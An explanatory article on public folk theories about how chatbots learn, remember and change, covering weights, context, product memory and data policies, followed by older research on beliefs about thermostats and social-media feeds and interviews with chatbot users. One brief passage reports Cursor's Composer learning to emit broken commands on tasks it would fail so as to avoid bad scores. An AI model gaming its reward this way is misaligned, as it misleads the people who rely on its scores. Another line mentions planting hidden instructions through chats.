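# Public beliefs about how chatbots learn, remember and change

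## How chatbots learn, remember and change

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a company announcement of June 2026, reports that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. Few of them have studied machine learning, but they all need some idea of how the system works to decide, for example, whether to mention an illness, or to judge whether correcting a mistake today will help tomorrow.

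Researchers call this kind of informal explanation a folk theory. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) describes folk theories as intuitive, often partial accounts that help people make sense of a technology and decide how to act toward it. The word "folk" refers to the style of explanation, not the person's education, and Lin points out that an expert can hold both a technical account and a folk theory of the same system. Many people share a folk theory, whereas a mental model is one person's working picture of a system. Neither term implies error. Some folk theories about chatbots are right, while others are right about one product but wrong about its competitor, or were right until the product changed.

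### Training and chatting

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a file of numbers many gigabytes in size. Each number sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the numbers start out random and that training adjusts them until the network does its job well. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, divides training into two phases. In the first, the developer spends months running terabytes of text, much of it from the open web, through the model until it can continue a sentence. In the second, further tuning on sample answers and human preferences turns the model into an assistant. Lin stresses that this tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral model.

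The developer then freezes the weights and puts the model into service. Willison, a software developer who writes about these tools, relays a description by Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, of Claude as a static file that tens of thousands of identical servers load without changing it. Two people using the same version of Claude are using copies of the same weights, and their conversations don't change those weights.

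Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the whole conversation again as part of one long text, called the context. The context contains the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), all the messages so far, the new message and anything the product adds, such as a web page it has looked up. The model uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next token (about three-quarters of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the step until the reply is complete. So if a user gives her name in her first message and asks for it in her tenth, a correct answer shows only that the first message was still in the context. Contexts have a maximum length, and when a conversation exceeds it, the details at the beginning drop out.

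Willison had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT, hoping to train a better bot, and he told them it was a waste of time. He wrote that it is not irrational to avoid chatbots so as not to contribute training data, because many companies' terms let them use conversations to improve later models. The mistake is to confuse the chat, which does not change the model's weights, with a training run that the developer may carry out months later on stored copies of many chats.

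### Three kinds of memory

Lin sorts what people loosely call a chatbot's memory into three kinds. Parametric memory is the information from the training data that the weights retain in compressed and lossy form. Contextual memory is the text the model is given for the current reply, and it lasts only as long as that text does. External memory is everything the product stores outside the model and can put back into the context later, such as user profiles, documents and logs.

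The external kind includes product memory and chat logs. Product memory is a set of notes or summaries about a user that the software makes and gives to the model in later chats. Chat logs are the company's stored copies of conversations, which staff may review and which may become training data. A user can have one without the other. For example, someone who switches memory off but keeps a chat history has logs but no product memory.

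Most arguments over whether chatbots remember come down to two opposite beliefs that Lin treats as a single misconception: "it learns from my chats and remembers me" and "it remembers nothing". Each is true of part of the system. A chatbot with product memory does bring up a user's job or diet weeks later, but that doesn't mean the model itself has changed. People who insist that the model is stateless are right about the weights, but notes and logs persist outside the model, and Lin locates many of the privacy risks in that storage. Lin suggests asking where a given piece of information is stored, who can reuse it and under what policy, rather than whether the model remembers.

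Willison wrote in May 2024 that every new chat starts from a blank slate. This is still true of a model's weights, which a chat does not change. But ChatGPT could already carry some information from one chat to another, an exception Willison noted, and it now normally does so.

### ChatGPT's memory, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's saved memories feature in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote short notes during a conversation, usually on a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Willison called this a relatively simple prompting trick, in which the model triggers a function that records a note and the software adds it, hidden from the user, to the context of future chats. ChatGPT showed users when it added a note, and they could read and edit the full list.

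The saved notes became outdated. OpenAI compares the experience to talking with someone who jotted down a few things and forgot the rest. Thurrott (2026) repeats the company's example of two notes that could be stored together, one about training for a marathon and one about a sprained ankle. In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that goes through the chat history and writes memories without being asked. It ran alongside the saved notes for a year.

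The current system, Dreaming V3, dates from 4 June 2026. OpenAI describes it as a memory built on the background process. It revises entries as time passes, so an upcoming trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. Paying subscribers in the United States got it first, with other countries and free accounts due to follow over the next few weeks. OpenAI says it had cut the computing needed to serve free users by a factor of about five. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* notes that free accounts did not previously have dreaming. Free and paying users could therefore have given different but accurate accounts of what ChatGPT remembered in early 2026.

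Users can now read and correct a memory summary, and a "Sources" display under some replies shows which past chats or files went into them. In 2024, the list of saved notes was the memory itself. *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, states that the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still draw on, and that Sources may not show every factor behind a reply. Users have less to do than they did in 2024, but they get a less exact view of what the system holds.

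None of this changes the model's weights. By OpenAI's description, dreaming supplies context to later conversations, as the saved notes did. The announcement says dreaming lets ChatGPT "learn" from many conversations, while OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. These are separate processes with separate settings, but a user who reads both pages could reasonably confuse them.

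### Where one sentence goes

Suppose a user has a personal ChatGPT account with memory on and the other settings unchanged. She types that her sister has epilepsy and asks what to do during a seizure.

At first the sentence is just part of the context. The model needs it to answer, so no training setting affects it at this point. The user can see it, and so can anyone she sends a shared link to. If she opens a new chat, its context does not contain the old transcript.

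ChatGPT may still have recorded the sister's condition as a saved memory or included it in the background summary, so a later question about a family holiday could bring up epilepsy unprompted. According to OpenAI, deleting the chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. To get rid of the information, she has to remove both, plus any file or connected app that contains it. "Don't mention this again" makes future references less likely but does not delete any source. If she turns memory off but keeps her old chats, turning it on again later can produce new memories from them. OpenAI may also keep a log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days. Opting out of training does not affect saved memories or the summary, since OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes memory and training as separate settings.

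OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that the company keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them. A deleted chat disappears from the user's screen at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, unless the company has already removed identifying details and unlinked it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. OpenAI allows a limited number of authorised staff and outside contractors to open user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters and improve models. Opting out of training prevents only the last of these uses.

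The remaining stage, training, may never happen. This account has the setting "Improve the model for everyone" turned on, so OpenAI may use the conversation to train a later model, after taking steps to reduce the personal information in the data. It may use remembered information in the same way. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations if the user opts out, but does not mention older ones in that promise. If she gives the first-aid answer a thumbs up, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even if she has opted out.

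Once a training run has used the sentence, it can't simply be withdrawn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a developer can delete a document that a chatbot looks up, but nobody yet knows how to remove something reliably from the weights. This is the problem of unlearning. Whether a model could then repeat the sentence to somebody else depends on memorisation. Lin reports that models do reproduce pieces of their training data, especially boilerplate and famous passages, but that most output recombines patterns from many sources. A model is unlikely to repeat one unremarkable sentence about an unnamed sister word for word, and more likely to repeat a distinctive text that appears many times in the data.

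Every control in this example belongs to the user. The sister, whose illness it is, has none.

### Defaults at three companies

Other companies would have handled the same sentence somewhat differently. Google sets out its rules in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its question-and-answer pages, last updated in August 2026. Anthropic sets out its rules in *How long do you store my data?* and *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* The table covers personal accounts only.

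| | ChatGPT (Free, Plus, Pro) | Gemini | Claude (Free, Pro, Max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | On unless the user turns it off | Tied to "Keep Activity", the setting that also saves chat history | The user has to choose |
| Effect of turning it off | New conversations stay out of training | Future chats stay out of training and out of the saved history | New chats stay out, and so do stored ones in future runs |
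| Effect of deleting a chat | Removal within 30 days, with exceptions | Chats that human reviewers have seen stay for up to three years, detached from the account | Removal within 30 days, with exceptions, and no use in future training |
| Effect of rating a reply | The whole conversation may go to training | With Keep Activity off, the last 24 hours of chats may go with the rating | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years |

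Anthropic's policy is the newest of the three. In 2025 it told consumer users that after 8 October they would have to choose a training setting to keep using Claude. If users allow training, Anthropic can store their data in de-identified form for up to five years; otherwise the existing 30-day retention period still applies.

"Opt-out" means different things in different products. A ChatGPT user can refuse training and keep a chat history, while a Gemini user who refuses training also loses the history of future chats. Claude's setting also covers chats Anthropic already holds, but not models it has already trained or training runs under way. All three companies make exceptions for safety. Anthropic may still improve its internal safety models using conversations that its automated filters flag, and Google's human reviewers may still see chats to protect the service. OpenAI may train on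 sessions in a cybersecurity access programme even when the user's general setting is off. Business accounts follow different rules, and OpenAI does not train on them by default.

Willison explained in 2024 why people distrust these switches even when companies describe them accurately. Users who picture the chatbot as a listener, like a friend who has been told to disregard gossip, have good reason to doubt that any setting could make it forget a message. The doubt makes much less sense once they understand that the message is a row in a log, which the company either copies into a training set or doesn't. They still have to take the company's word for which it does.

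### Whether any chatbot learns as it goes

The folk theory that a chatbot's weights change with every conversation is wrong for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as their makers describe them at the end of 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say they train their models on stored data, separately from the chat itself. Anthropic also refers to training runs "already in progress", which implies that training happens in distinct rounds.

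The belief is much closer to the truth for a product outside this group. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, retrains its coding model on its users' behaviour. In each cycle, engineers gather billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turn users' reactions into scores, and use the scores to compute a change to all the weights. They then test the new version and release it. The cycle takes about five hours, so the model can change several times a day. In a comparison between versions, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Cursor says that releasing a version of its autocompletion model and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

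The cycle has also taught Composer unwanted behavior. The engineers at first discarded cases in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. However, Composer does not learn within a conversation. Its weights stay fixed during any one reply and change in updates that combine data from many users and pass a test before release.

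xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has made the loosest public statements on the subject. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI said that the millions of people on the social network X let it quickly find where the model's training needed work, as CBS News reported. In February 2026 the company's head, Elon Musk, promised weekly improvements drawing on user feedback, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog. Both statements fit a company that reads complaints and ships frequent updates. Neither describes weights that change while people chat.

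One reason for the caution is security. The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that if chats fed directly into the weights, an attacker could plant a hidden instruction through ordinary use and wait for the model to gain access to something valuable, such as a means of payment. Research on "continual learning" continues, and Lawfare advises people who assess policy proposals to account for models that update themselves in use. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* applies the term to any lasting change that a system makes from its own experience, whether in its stored memory, instructions or weights. A headline about a chatbot that learns on the job may therefore refer only to improvements to its stored memory.

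### How one user can affect another

Users' conversations with a chatbot do influence what it tells other people, in several ways. The slowest is training, in which a company collects and filters conversations, then uses them to train a later model for all users. One person's chats have a tiny effect on that model, but all the chats together can change how it writes and what it knows.

Ratings work on a similar timescale, but they spread general tendencies, such as longer answers or a warmer tone. When people prefer one answer to another, or when Google's reviewers mark a reply as poor and suggest a better one, the developer can use those judgements to adjust the model's weights. This can change how the chatbot answers other users without repeating any sentence from anyone's chat.

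A web page that one person publishes may enter some future training set, but a chatbot with web search can also fetch the page the same day and put it into a stranger's context. The page then influences the answer the stranger gets without changing the model's weights.

Some products are designed to share data between users. ChatGPT has shared projects and custom versions that include files their maker uploaded. In Gemini, the creator of a small app built with the Canvas feature can see whatever other people enter into it, and Google warns that anyone with an app's public link can view and edit its data. Lastly, a bug may show one customer's data to another, or an intruder may get into the logs, the risk that Willison considered common to every cloud service.

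In the most alarming version of the belief, the model picks up a secret that one person types on Monday and repeats it in a stranger's chat on Tuesday. A model with fixed weights cannot do this, and no route on this list fits that description. If the stranger did see the secret, it probably came through a fault, a shared space or a public page. An apparent leak may also be a coincidence, because the same weights give similar answers to similar questions, and two people who compare their chats may misread the similarity.

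The distinction also matters for company policy and law. Willison worried about companies that ban chatbots because they believe the model instantly memorises every message and may repeat it to outsiders. These companies have a legitimate concern about logs and later training, but their bans are aimed at instant memorisation instead. He also feared that lawmakers with the same belief would write rules against invented dangers and leave the real ones unaddressed.

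### Why a chatbot changes

A chatbot may become terser, ruder or worse at arithmetic for several reasons other than learning, but people who notice such a change often conclude that it has learned something.

When a chatbot's behavior changes, the company may have released a new model with new weights. Users may not all receive it at once, since developers compare versions by giving them to different users at the same time, as Jackson and colleagues did with Composer. Or the company may have rewritten the system prompt, which can change the chatbot's tone and rules for everyone without any training. Lin attributes the familiar assistant voice partly to long, cautious system prompts.

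Filters around the model can change as well. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the company's servers check both questions and answers, and cut off or overwrite replies on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Some of the censorship is also in the weights, so a person who runs the downloaded model elsewhere avoids only the part imposed by the filters. Access to sources can also affect a chatbot's answers. In one test that Lin cites, adding web retrieval raised the factual accuracy of OpenAI's model GPT-4 by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent without changing the model.

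A change in product memory affects only one user. For example, a stray note that she prefers short answers could make ChatGPT seem curt to her but not to other people she asks. A serving fault, an error in the machines or software that run the model, can worsen replies for only some users until engineers repair it. Other differences are due to chance. The software usually draws each token from the model's probabilities with some randomness, so the same question can get a good answer and then a poor one a minute later.

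A user can rule out a few of these explanations. Asking the same question several times shows roughly how much replies vary by chance, and asking it in a temporary chat with personalisation off rules out memory. A new system prompt, a small retraining and a new filter are much harder to tell apart from outside, because each can change the replies in the same way. Lin calls the line between weights and filters "empirically opaque" for any model whose weights the company doesn't release, which includes the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

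## Beliefs about earlier systems, from thermostats to news feeds

For decades before ChatGPT, researchers studied how people explain machines they can't see into, such as heating controls, home computers and social media feeds. Their work supplied much of the vocabulary and many of the methods for studying beliefs about chatbots.

### Two theories of the thermostat

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Kempton (1986) chose thermostats partly because nobody has to study them at school. Many people adjust one every day, so they must have some idea of what the dial does, and instruments can record each adjustment automatically. Kempton drew on general interviews about energy with 30 Michigan households and on eight interviews with a total of 12 people that focused on warmth and thermostats. He also had hourly thermostat settings that Princeton researchers had recorded over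 two years in 26 New Jersey townhouses.

Some people thought that a thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it at the chosen level. Kempton calls this the feedback theory. In this theory, the furnace has only one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer but does not warm the house faster. Other people thought that the dial worked like a tap or a gas burner, and that turning it further made more heat flow. Kempton calls this the valve theory. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct, and the valve theory as wrong.

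A well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, gave the clearest account of the valve theory. He compared the thermostat to a car's gas pedal. If he was cold, he might turn it up high to get a lot of hot air quickly, although he felt this was sinful and that he ought to wait. Bill described himself as ignorant about such devices, yet he had a detailed theory with predictions and operating rules. When he recalled that his parents' furnace used to switch itself on and off at night, he supposed that some sophisticated thermostats could regulate themselves. Seven months later, he told Kempton he had forgotten this idea and probably gone back to his old habits.

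Kempton estimated that between 25 and 50 per cent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. The estimate rests on thin evidence from 12 informants, two of whom held the theory in full and at least three of whom held part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 rural homes, 62 per cent of residents said a cold house would warm up sooner with the thermostat on full. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, the share who would turn the dial past the temperature they wanted varied from 24 to 46 per cent, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand.

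Kempton also asked how well each theory served people who wanted to be comfortable without spending too much, and the valve theory did fairly well. According to the valve theory, people should turn up the thermostat in colder weather. This helps in many houses because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold, although a self-regulating thermostat should make it unnecessary. The theory also implies that people who come home to a cold house should choose a high setting at first. The air warms no faster, but when it reaches its usual temperature, the walls and furniture are still cold and people feel chilly, so a short spell of extra heat helps. Valve theorists also correctly expect a lower setting to use less fuel, though the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls.

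The more accurate theory could mislead people. One woman told Kempton that her husband thought turning the heat down saved nothing, because the furnace would have to warm everything up again afterwards. He understood that the thermostat was a switch but had no theory of heat loss.

The valve theory had drawbacks too. People who held it seemed to adjust the dial more than necessary, and they wasted fuel if they forgot to turn it back down. In one of the New Jersey houses, somebody changed the setting at least once an hour when anyone was likely to be awake. In another, people changed it around bedtimes, mealtimes and departures. Kempton took these patterns as signs of the two theories, but nobody had interviewed the residents, and he conceded that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the first pattern. The evidence connecting belief with behaviour is therefore the weakest part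 of the study.

Kempton did not conclude that everyone should learn the feedback theory. Learning it would save some effort and the fuel wasted when people forget to turn the thermostat back down, but it might also remove their reason for turning the heat down at night, which saves far more. He did see arguments for converting people to it, including evidence that they choose the feedback theory on their own when they can see the system operate.

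The right answer also depends on the furnace. The blog post *thermostats mental models and physics* (2013) describes its writer's newer furnace, which has a modulating gas valve that can vary how much heat it produces. Engineers had accepted in 1986 that a furnace produces heat at only one rate, but that was false of this furnace.

### Security advice that people ignore

Wrong ideas about computer security can harm strangers as well as the computer's owner, while a wrong idea about a thermostat mostly affects one household's comfort and bills. In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) identified eight folk models among home computer users, four of viruses and other malicious software and four of the hackers who break in. People used these models to choose security software, to decide which expert advice to follow, and to justify ignoring the rest.

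Someone who thinks that hackers only go after banks and rich people will find advice about protecting a computer full of holiday photographs irrelevant. Repeating the advice won't help, because the person has understood it and has a reason for rejecting it.

Wash used the models to explain why botnets are so difficult to eliminate. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, often to attack somebody else. People who think attacks only target the computer's owner have little reason to guard against attacks aimed at others. Wash argues that botnets exploit these gaps in people's understanding, so many home users take no steps against them.

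Interviews may make such beliefs look firmer than they are. Wash and Rader surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users for *Too Much Knowledge*, and many reported only weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers. Someone interviewed about viruses for half an hour will usually come up with an explanation, even if they had never needed one before.

### A filter that most users hadn't noticed

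Kempton's informants knew that they had a thermostat, but Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, studied Facebook's News Feed software, which many people did not know existed. It weighed close to 100,000 factors to decide which posts to show a person, and it left out many posts by friends.

The researchers recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They used quotas to roughly match the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, but the sample was not random. The study ran from April to November 2013, according to Social Science Space. Interviewers asked participants whether a public story shared by a hypothetical friend named Sarah would appear in their feeds. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5 per cent) did not know that Facebook filtered anything. When they missed a post, they assumed that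 they had scrolled too quickly or visited too rarely.

Most of the other 15 had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw some friends' posts far more often than others', and seven reasoned that there was too much material for Facebook to show it all. Only three had learned about the filter from other people or from the news. More active users were more likely to know about it, but people who had been members for longer or had more friends were not. All seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, and they mentioned Facebook's statistics on how many people each post had reached. With 40 participants, the study can't establish whether those statistics caused the awareness or whether curious people are more likely to run pages.

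The team then used a program called FeedVis to show participants two columns side by side, one with every post their friends had made over a period of up to a week, and one with the posts Facebook had shown them. Fifteen of the previously unaware participants were very surprised. Eleven discovered that they had been wrong about particular friends because Facebook had hidden those friends' posts. Seven had thought that these friends never posted, and a few believed that the friends had left Facebook. Others had taken the silence personally, including the woman whose remark gave the paper its title, who had concluded that she and the other person weren't close.

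Nineteen participants, including some who already knew about the filter, were dissatisfied or angry. Much of this wore off during the session. When the researchers let them rearrange their feeds, participants moved 43 per cent of their friends to a different level of visibility, but only 17 per cent of the sampled posts. More than half of them came to appreciate the filter, often after seeing how many of the missing posts were birthday greetings and other exchanges between friends that had nothing to do with them.

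Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 replied to a follow-up email. Twenty-one said they had begun to manipulate what they saw, by changing their settings or by being more deliberate about what they liked. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. The woman who had misjudged her friendship had stopped using Facebook because she felt the company had lied to her. The study gives good evidence of how people react when they first see the filter. Its evidence that seeing the filter improved their use of Facebook in the long run is weaker, because the follow-up relied on people's own reports, had no comparison group, and was missing a quarter of the participants.

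### Competing theories of the feed

Participants had also offered theories about how the filter worked. The researchers saved these for a second paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), which describes ten. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* gives examples in the participants' own words. Some thought they saw more posts from the people they interacted with most, and others that posts spread when many people liked them. One person was convinced that plain text posts reached more people than posts with a photo or video. Others believed that new friends got extra exposure, that frequent posters crowded out people who posted less, or that Facebook picked posts at random. In what the researchers called the Eye of Providence theory, Facebook was all-seeing and ultimately unknowable.

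When asked how they would change their feeds, participants drew on only two of the ten theories: that interacting with a friend brings more of that friend's posts, and that settings such as "hide" control what appears. Eight participants could think of no method. One, who wanted to see a post by her cousin, said of Facebook, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!" Bill's theory of the thermostat was wrong, but he could still use it to decide which way to turn the dial. The Eye of Providence theory offers no similar way to control a feed.

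Rader and Gray (2015) instead surveyed people, asking whether their News Feed showed every post their Facebook friends made. They analysed the written answers and found a wide range of beliefs. *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017) reports that some of the answers gave specific causes, such as the platform trying to show relevant or popular posts.

Users have difficulty testing their theories about a feed because acting on a theory changes the posts they see. Suppose a woman decides that an old friend has become dull and skips his posts. The software may then show her fewer of them, and she may conclude that he has stopped posting. Some people in the Facebook study used this effect on purpose, including one who ignored certain friends so that their posts would disappear.

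Mistaken beliefs about a feed can also affect other people. Eslami and colleagues mention earlier research on users who blocked new mothers because they believed these women posted too many baby pictures. The feed showed the pictures often because they were popular with other users.

French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory*, studied such beliefs on a larger scale. They collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people. In a second study, with 1,547 people, they grouped the metaphors into underlying theories using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that tend to go together. They repeated the analysis with a third sample of 1,597. This approach can cover far more people than interviews, but a metaphor reveals less about what somebody would do.

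### A protest against a rumour

In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would stop showing posts in chronological order and would instead rank them by relevance to each user. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito and colleagues call the report false and say that Twitter did not make the changes. They collected 102,827 English-language tweets from five days of the protest, classified about 10,000 of them by hand and trained a program on those to classify the rest.

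In the hand-classified set, 68 per cent of the tweets were negative and fewer than one per cent were positive. These figures are weak evidence about Twitter users in general, because a hashtag that announces Twitter's death will mostly attract people who are upset. The content of the complaints is more informative. People objected that the change would spoil something they already relied on, such as following a match or an earthquake as it happened.

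Only 23 per cent of the hand-classified tweets contained any theory of what the algorithm would do. Most of those theories were vague predictions that it would ruin things, abolish chronological order or turn Twitter into Facebook. In about 31 per cent of the theories, the algorithm would choose posts by their popularity, the user's presumed interests or the company's own priorities. These more specific theories tended to appear alongside more specific complaints. DeVito and colleagues suggest that knowing more about algorithms may help people object in ways a company can act on. Another possible explanation is that some people write in more detail than others, whatever the subject.

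The numbers also depend on a broad definition of a theory. For Kempton, a theory had to use abstractions that support predictions and guide behaviour. DeVito and colleagues include opinions and attitudes about what a system may do, so a tweet that says only "Algorithms ruin everything" counts as a theory. Their 23 per cent is therefore not comparable with Kempton's estimate for the valve theory.

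### When the company denies it

DeVito and colleagues could compare the rumour about Twitter with what the company then did. Arguments about shadowbanning are much harder to settle. People use the word for various ways a platform may hide a user's posts or reduce their reach without telling the user. In 2020 the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said, "Shadowbanning is not a thing." The essay *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*, which quotes the remark, points out that users often can't tell whether a platform has suppressed their posts or other people just didn't like them.

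Companies' denials of shadowbanning depend partly on what the word means, since a company can deny it in the original sense and still do what many users mean by it. Inforrm (2022), a blog on media law, reports that Instagram, Facebook and Twitter generally deny shadowbanning in the original sense, which dates from 2001, while most platforms admit to reducing the visibility of some content. When users complain, companies have blamed technical glitches, unengaging posts or chance. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, says YouTube and Facebook have most clearly acknowledged reducing the reach of posts, under their "borderline content" policies.

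Cotter (2023), in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, describes "black box gaslighting". People assume that a platform knows its own algorithm best, and the platform can use that authority to make users doubt what they have learned about the algorithm and to discredit their criticism. The evidence comes from interviews with 17 Instagram influencers and from their community's posts, blogs and videos. Influencers have good reason to watch their reach closely, so they are not typical users, but they may notice changes that others miss.

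The study documents a dispute over who gets to say how Instagram works, but it does not measure how often Instagram reduced anyone's reach. An influencer can be mistaken that Instagram demoted her posts even if it does demote some posts. Neither her drop in views nor the company's general denial settles the question. Answering it would require records of how Instagram treated her posts, which the company holds.

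### From feeds to chatbots

Kempton's interview method transfers easily to chatbots. Bill could not say how a thermostat worked when Kempton asked for a technical description, but he explained it at once when Kempton asked how he used it. Chatbot users who say they know nothing about AI may likewise have firm ideas about what to type and what to keep private.

People probably reason about chatbots by analogy too, as Bill did when he understood the thermostat through gas pedals, food mixers and taps. Many people who started using chatbots in the 2020s had already spent years with feeds that responded to what they liked and hid. This gave them some reason to expect that correcting a chatbot would teach it in the same way, and the people who wrote to Willison about training ChatGPT seem to have expected this. None of these older studies tested whether beliefs about feeds carry over to chatbots,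 so this is only a plausible guess.

A theory that works can also become outdated when the system changes. DeVito (2021) notes that social platforms change constantly and give users few cues about when or what they have changed. Chatbot users likewise get few cues when the company rewrites the system prompt or replaces the model.

A FeedVis for a chatbot would be harder to build. The researchers could recover nearly every post by a participant's friends and mark the ones that Facebook left out. A chatbot composes its reply as it goes, so there is no complete list to compare the reply with. Someone can ask the same question with memory on and again with it off, but they will learn nothing about the system prompt or the training data from the comparison.

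The biggest difference between feeds and chatbots is that a chatbot can answer questions about itself. The Facebook users who discovered the filter did so by comparing, reasoning or hearing about it from someone else. A chatbot user can ask the chatbot whether it will remember a conversation or learn from it, and will get a fluent answer. If the model's training data predates a new memory feature and its context does not mention the feature, the chatbot may describe how the product used to work. It may also agree with a theory implied by the user's question. Researchers who interview chatbot users therefore need to ask whether a belief came from the chatbot or from somewhere else.

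## Interviews with chatbot users

*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhiping Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports remote interviews with 19 chatbot users in July and August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Eighteen used ChatGPT and one used Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The researchers found them through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and through their own acquaintances. Fourteen were under 35, and nine had a technical background. Each participant drew a diagram of what happens to a message and explained it to the interviewer. ChatGPT had no memory feature until 2024, so the diagrams dealt with how it produces replies and how users' messages improve it.

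### Replies, ratings and training

Participants explained how ChatGPT produces a reply in three ways. Four treated it as magic, with something unspecified happening between the message and the answer. Eight pictured a "super searcher" that picks out keywords, looks them up on the internet or in a database, and combines the results. Six described what the researchers call a "stochastic parrot", a single trained model that produces one word after another according to probabilities. This last explanation is essentially correct, and all six who gave it had technical backgrounds. Three others with technical backgrounds gave one of the simpler explanations.

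Seven of the eight interviewees who held the "super searcher" theory used the free version of ChatGPT, which at the time answered from its weights alone. The eighth used Bing's chatbot, which did search the web, so he was partly right about the chatbot he used. The theory fits today's chatbots better than it fitted ChatGPT in 2023, because many now fetch web pages before they answer.

Participants held two views of how their messages improve the system. Eight thought the company uses messages to work out whether a reply was satisfactory, and that the system later favours replies like the successful ones. Ten thought their messages become training data that could shape later replies. One gave no clear answer.

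Both theories are partly right, since developers use ratings and also train on chats. People who held the first theory wrongly assumed that the company uses only a rating of the conversation and not its contents. One woman could not see how the zip code she had typed could affect a future reply. People who thought this way found it hard to imagine that a model could memorise what they typed, and only three of the 19 participants raised that risk before the interviewers did.

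Of the ten who expected their input to become training data, eight thought it would go into a model that everyone shares. The other two believed that ChatGPT was building a personal model for each of them. One had noticed that its replies got much better during a conversation. She was probably right about the improvement, but it came from the growing context, since the model's weights had stayed the same. The other was reluctant to share her account because she thought another person's messages would spoil the training. Her reason was wrong, but it has since become sensible to avoid sharing an account, because ChatGPT's memory feature would now mix up its notes about two people.

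One man pasted his unpublished paper into ChatGPT a sentence or two at a time so that it could not remember the whole thing. He was right that his text might end up in training, but splitting it up gave him little protection because every sentence still went into the company's chat logs. Opting out of training would have addressed his worry more directly, but 14 of the 19 participants had never heard of the option. Six expected it to cover single conversations, like a browser's private window, but it covered the whole account.

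### What the chatbot remembers

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Shuning Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 Chinese users, held after memory had become a common chatbot feature. The participants were 19 to 27 years old, and most were students or graduates. The interviews took place online, in Chinese, and focused on ChatGPT's memory feature. The researchers sorted the answers into four views.

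Some participants thought that a chatbot's memory lasts for one conversation and disappears when they close the window. They opened a new chat to reset the system when it got stuck on a bad instruction. This often works because the model starts with a fresh context, but it does not clear product memory, so an unwanted saved note can carry over to the new chat.

The one-conversation view was correct for ChatGPT until it began saving notes. It became much less accurate on 10 April 2025, when OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's memory could draw on all of a user's past chats (quoted in Willison, *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, 2025). Several of the 18 participants also used other chatbots, such as the Chinese product Kimi, and the paper does not give the interview dates. Some answers that the researchers treat as misconceptions may therefore have accurately described a product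 the participant used.

Other participants thought of memory as an extension of the training data. One wondered whether the company took old chats, relabelled them and put them into the model. Product memory is separate from training, although the same conversation can be used for both. A person who confuses the two may expect every remembered detail to become available to strangers.

A third group thought the chatbot actively summarises the conversation. One participant described a model that analyses the conversation, extracts the points it needs and stores them in a separate memory. This is close to how ChatGPT's memory works, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) cites audits suggesting that the software creates the vast majority of entries in the background. Another participant said the system stacks the earlier dialogue on top of each new question, which is a good description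 of context.

Finally, some participants admitted that they didn't understand chatbot memory. One didn't know whether chatbots had a memory function, and another confused memory with uploading a document. Even a participant who did AI research had never used the memory feature.

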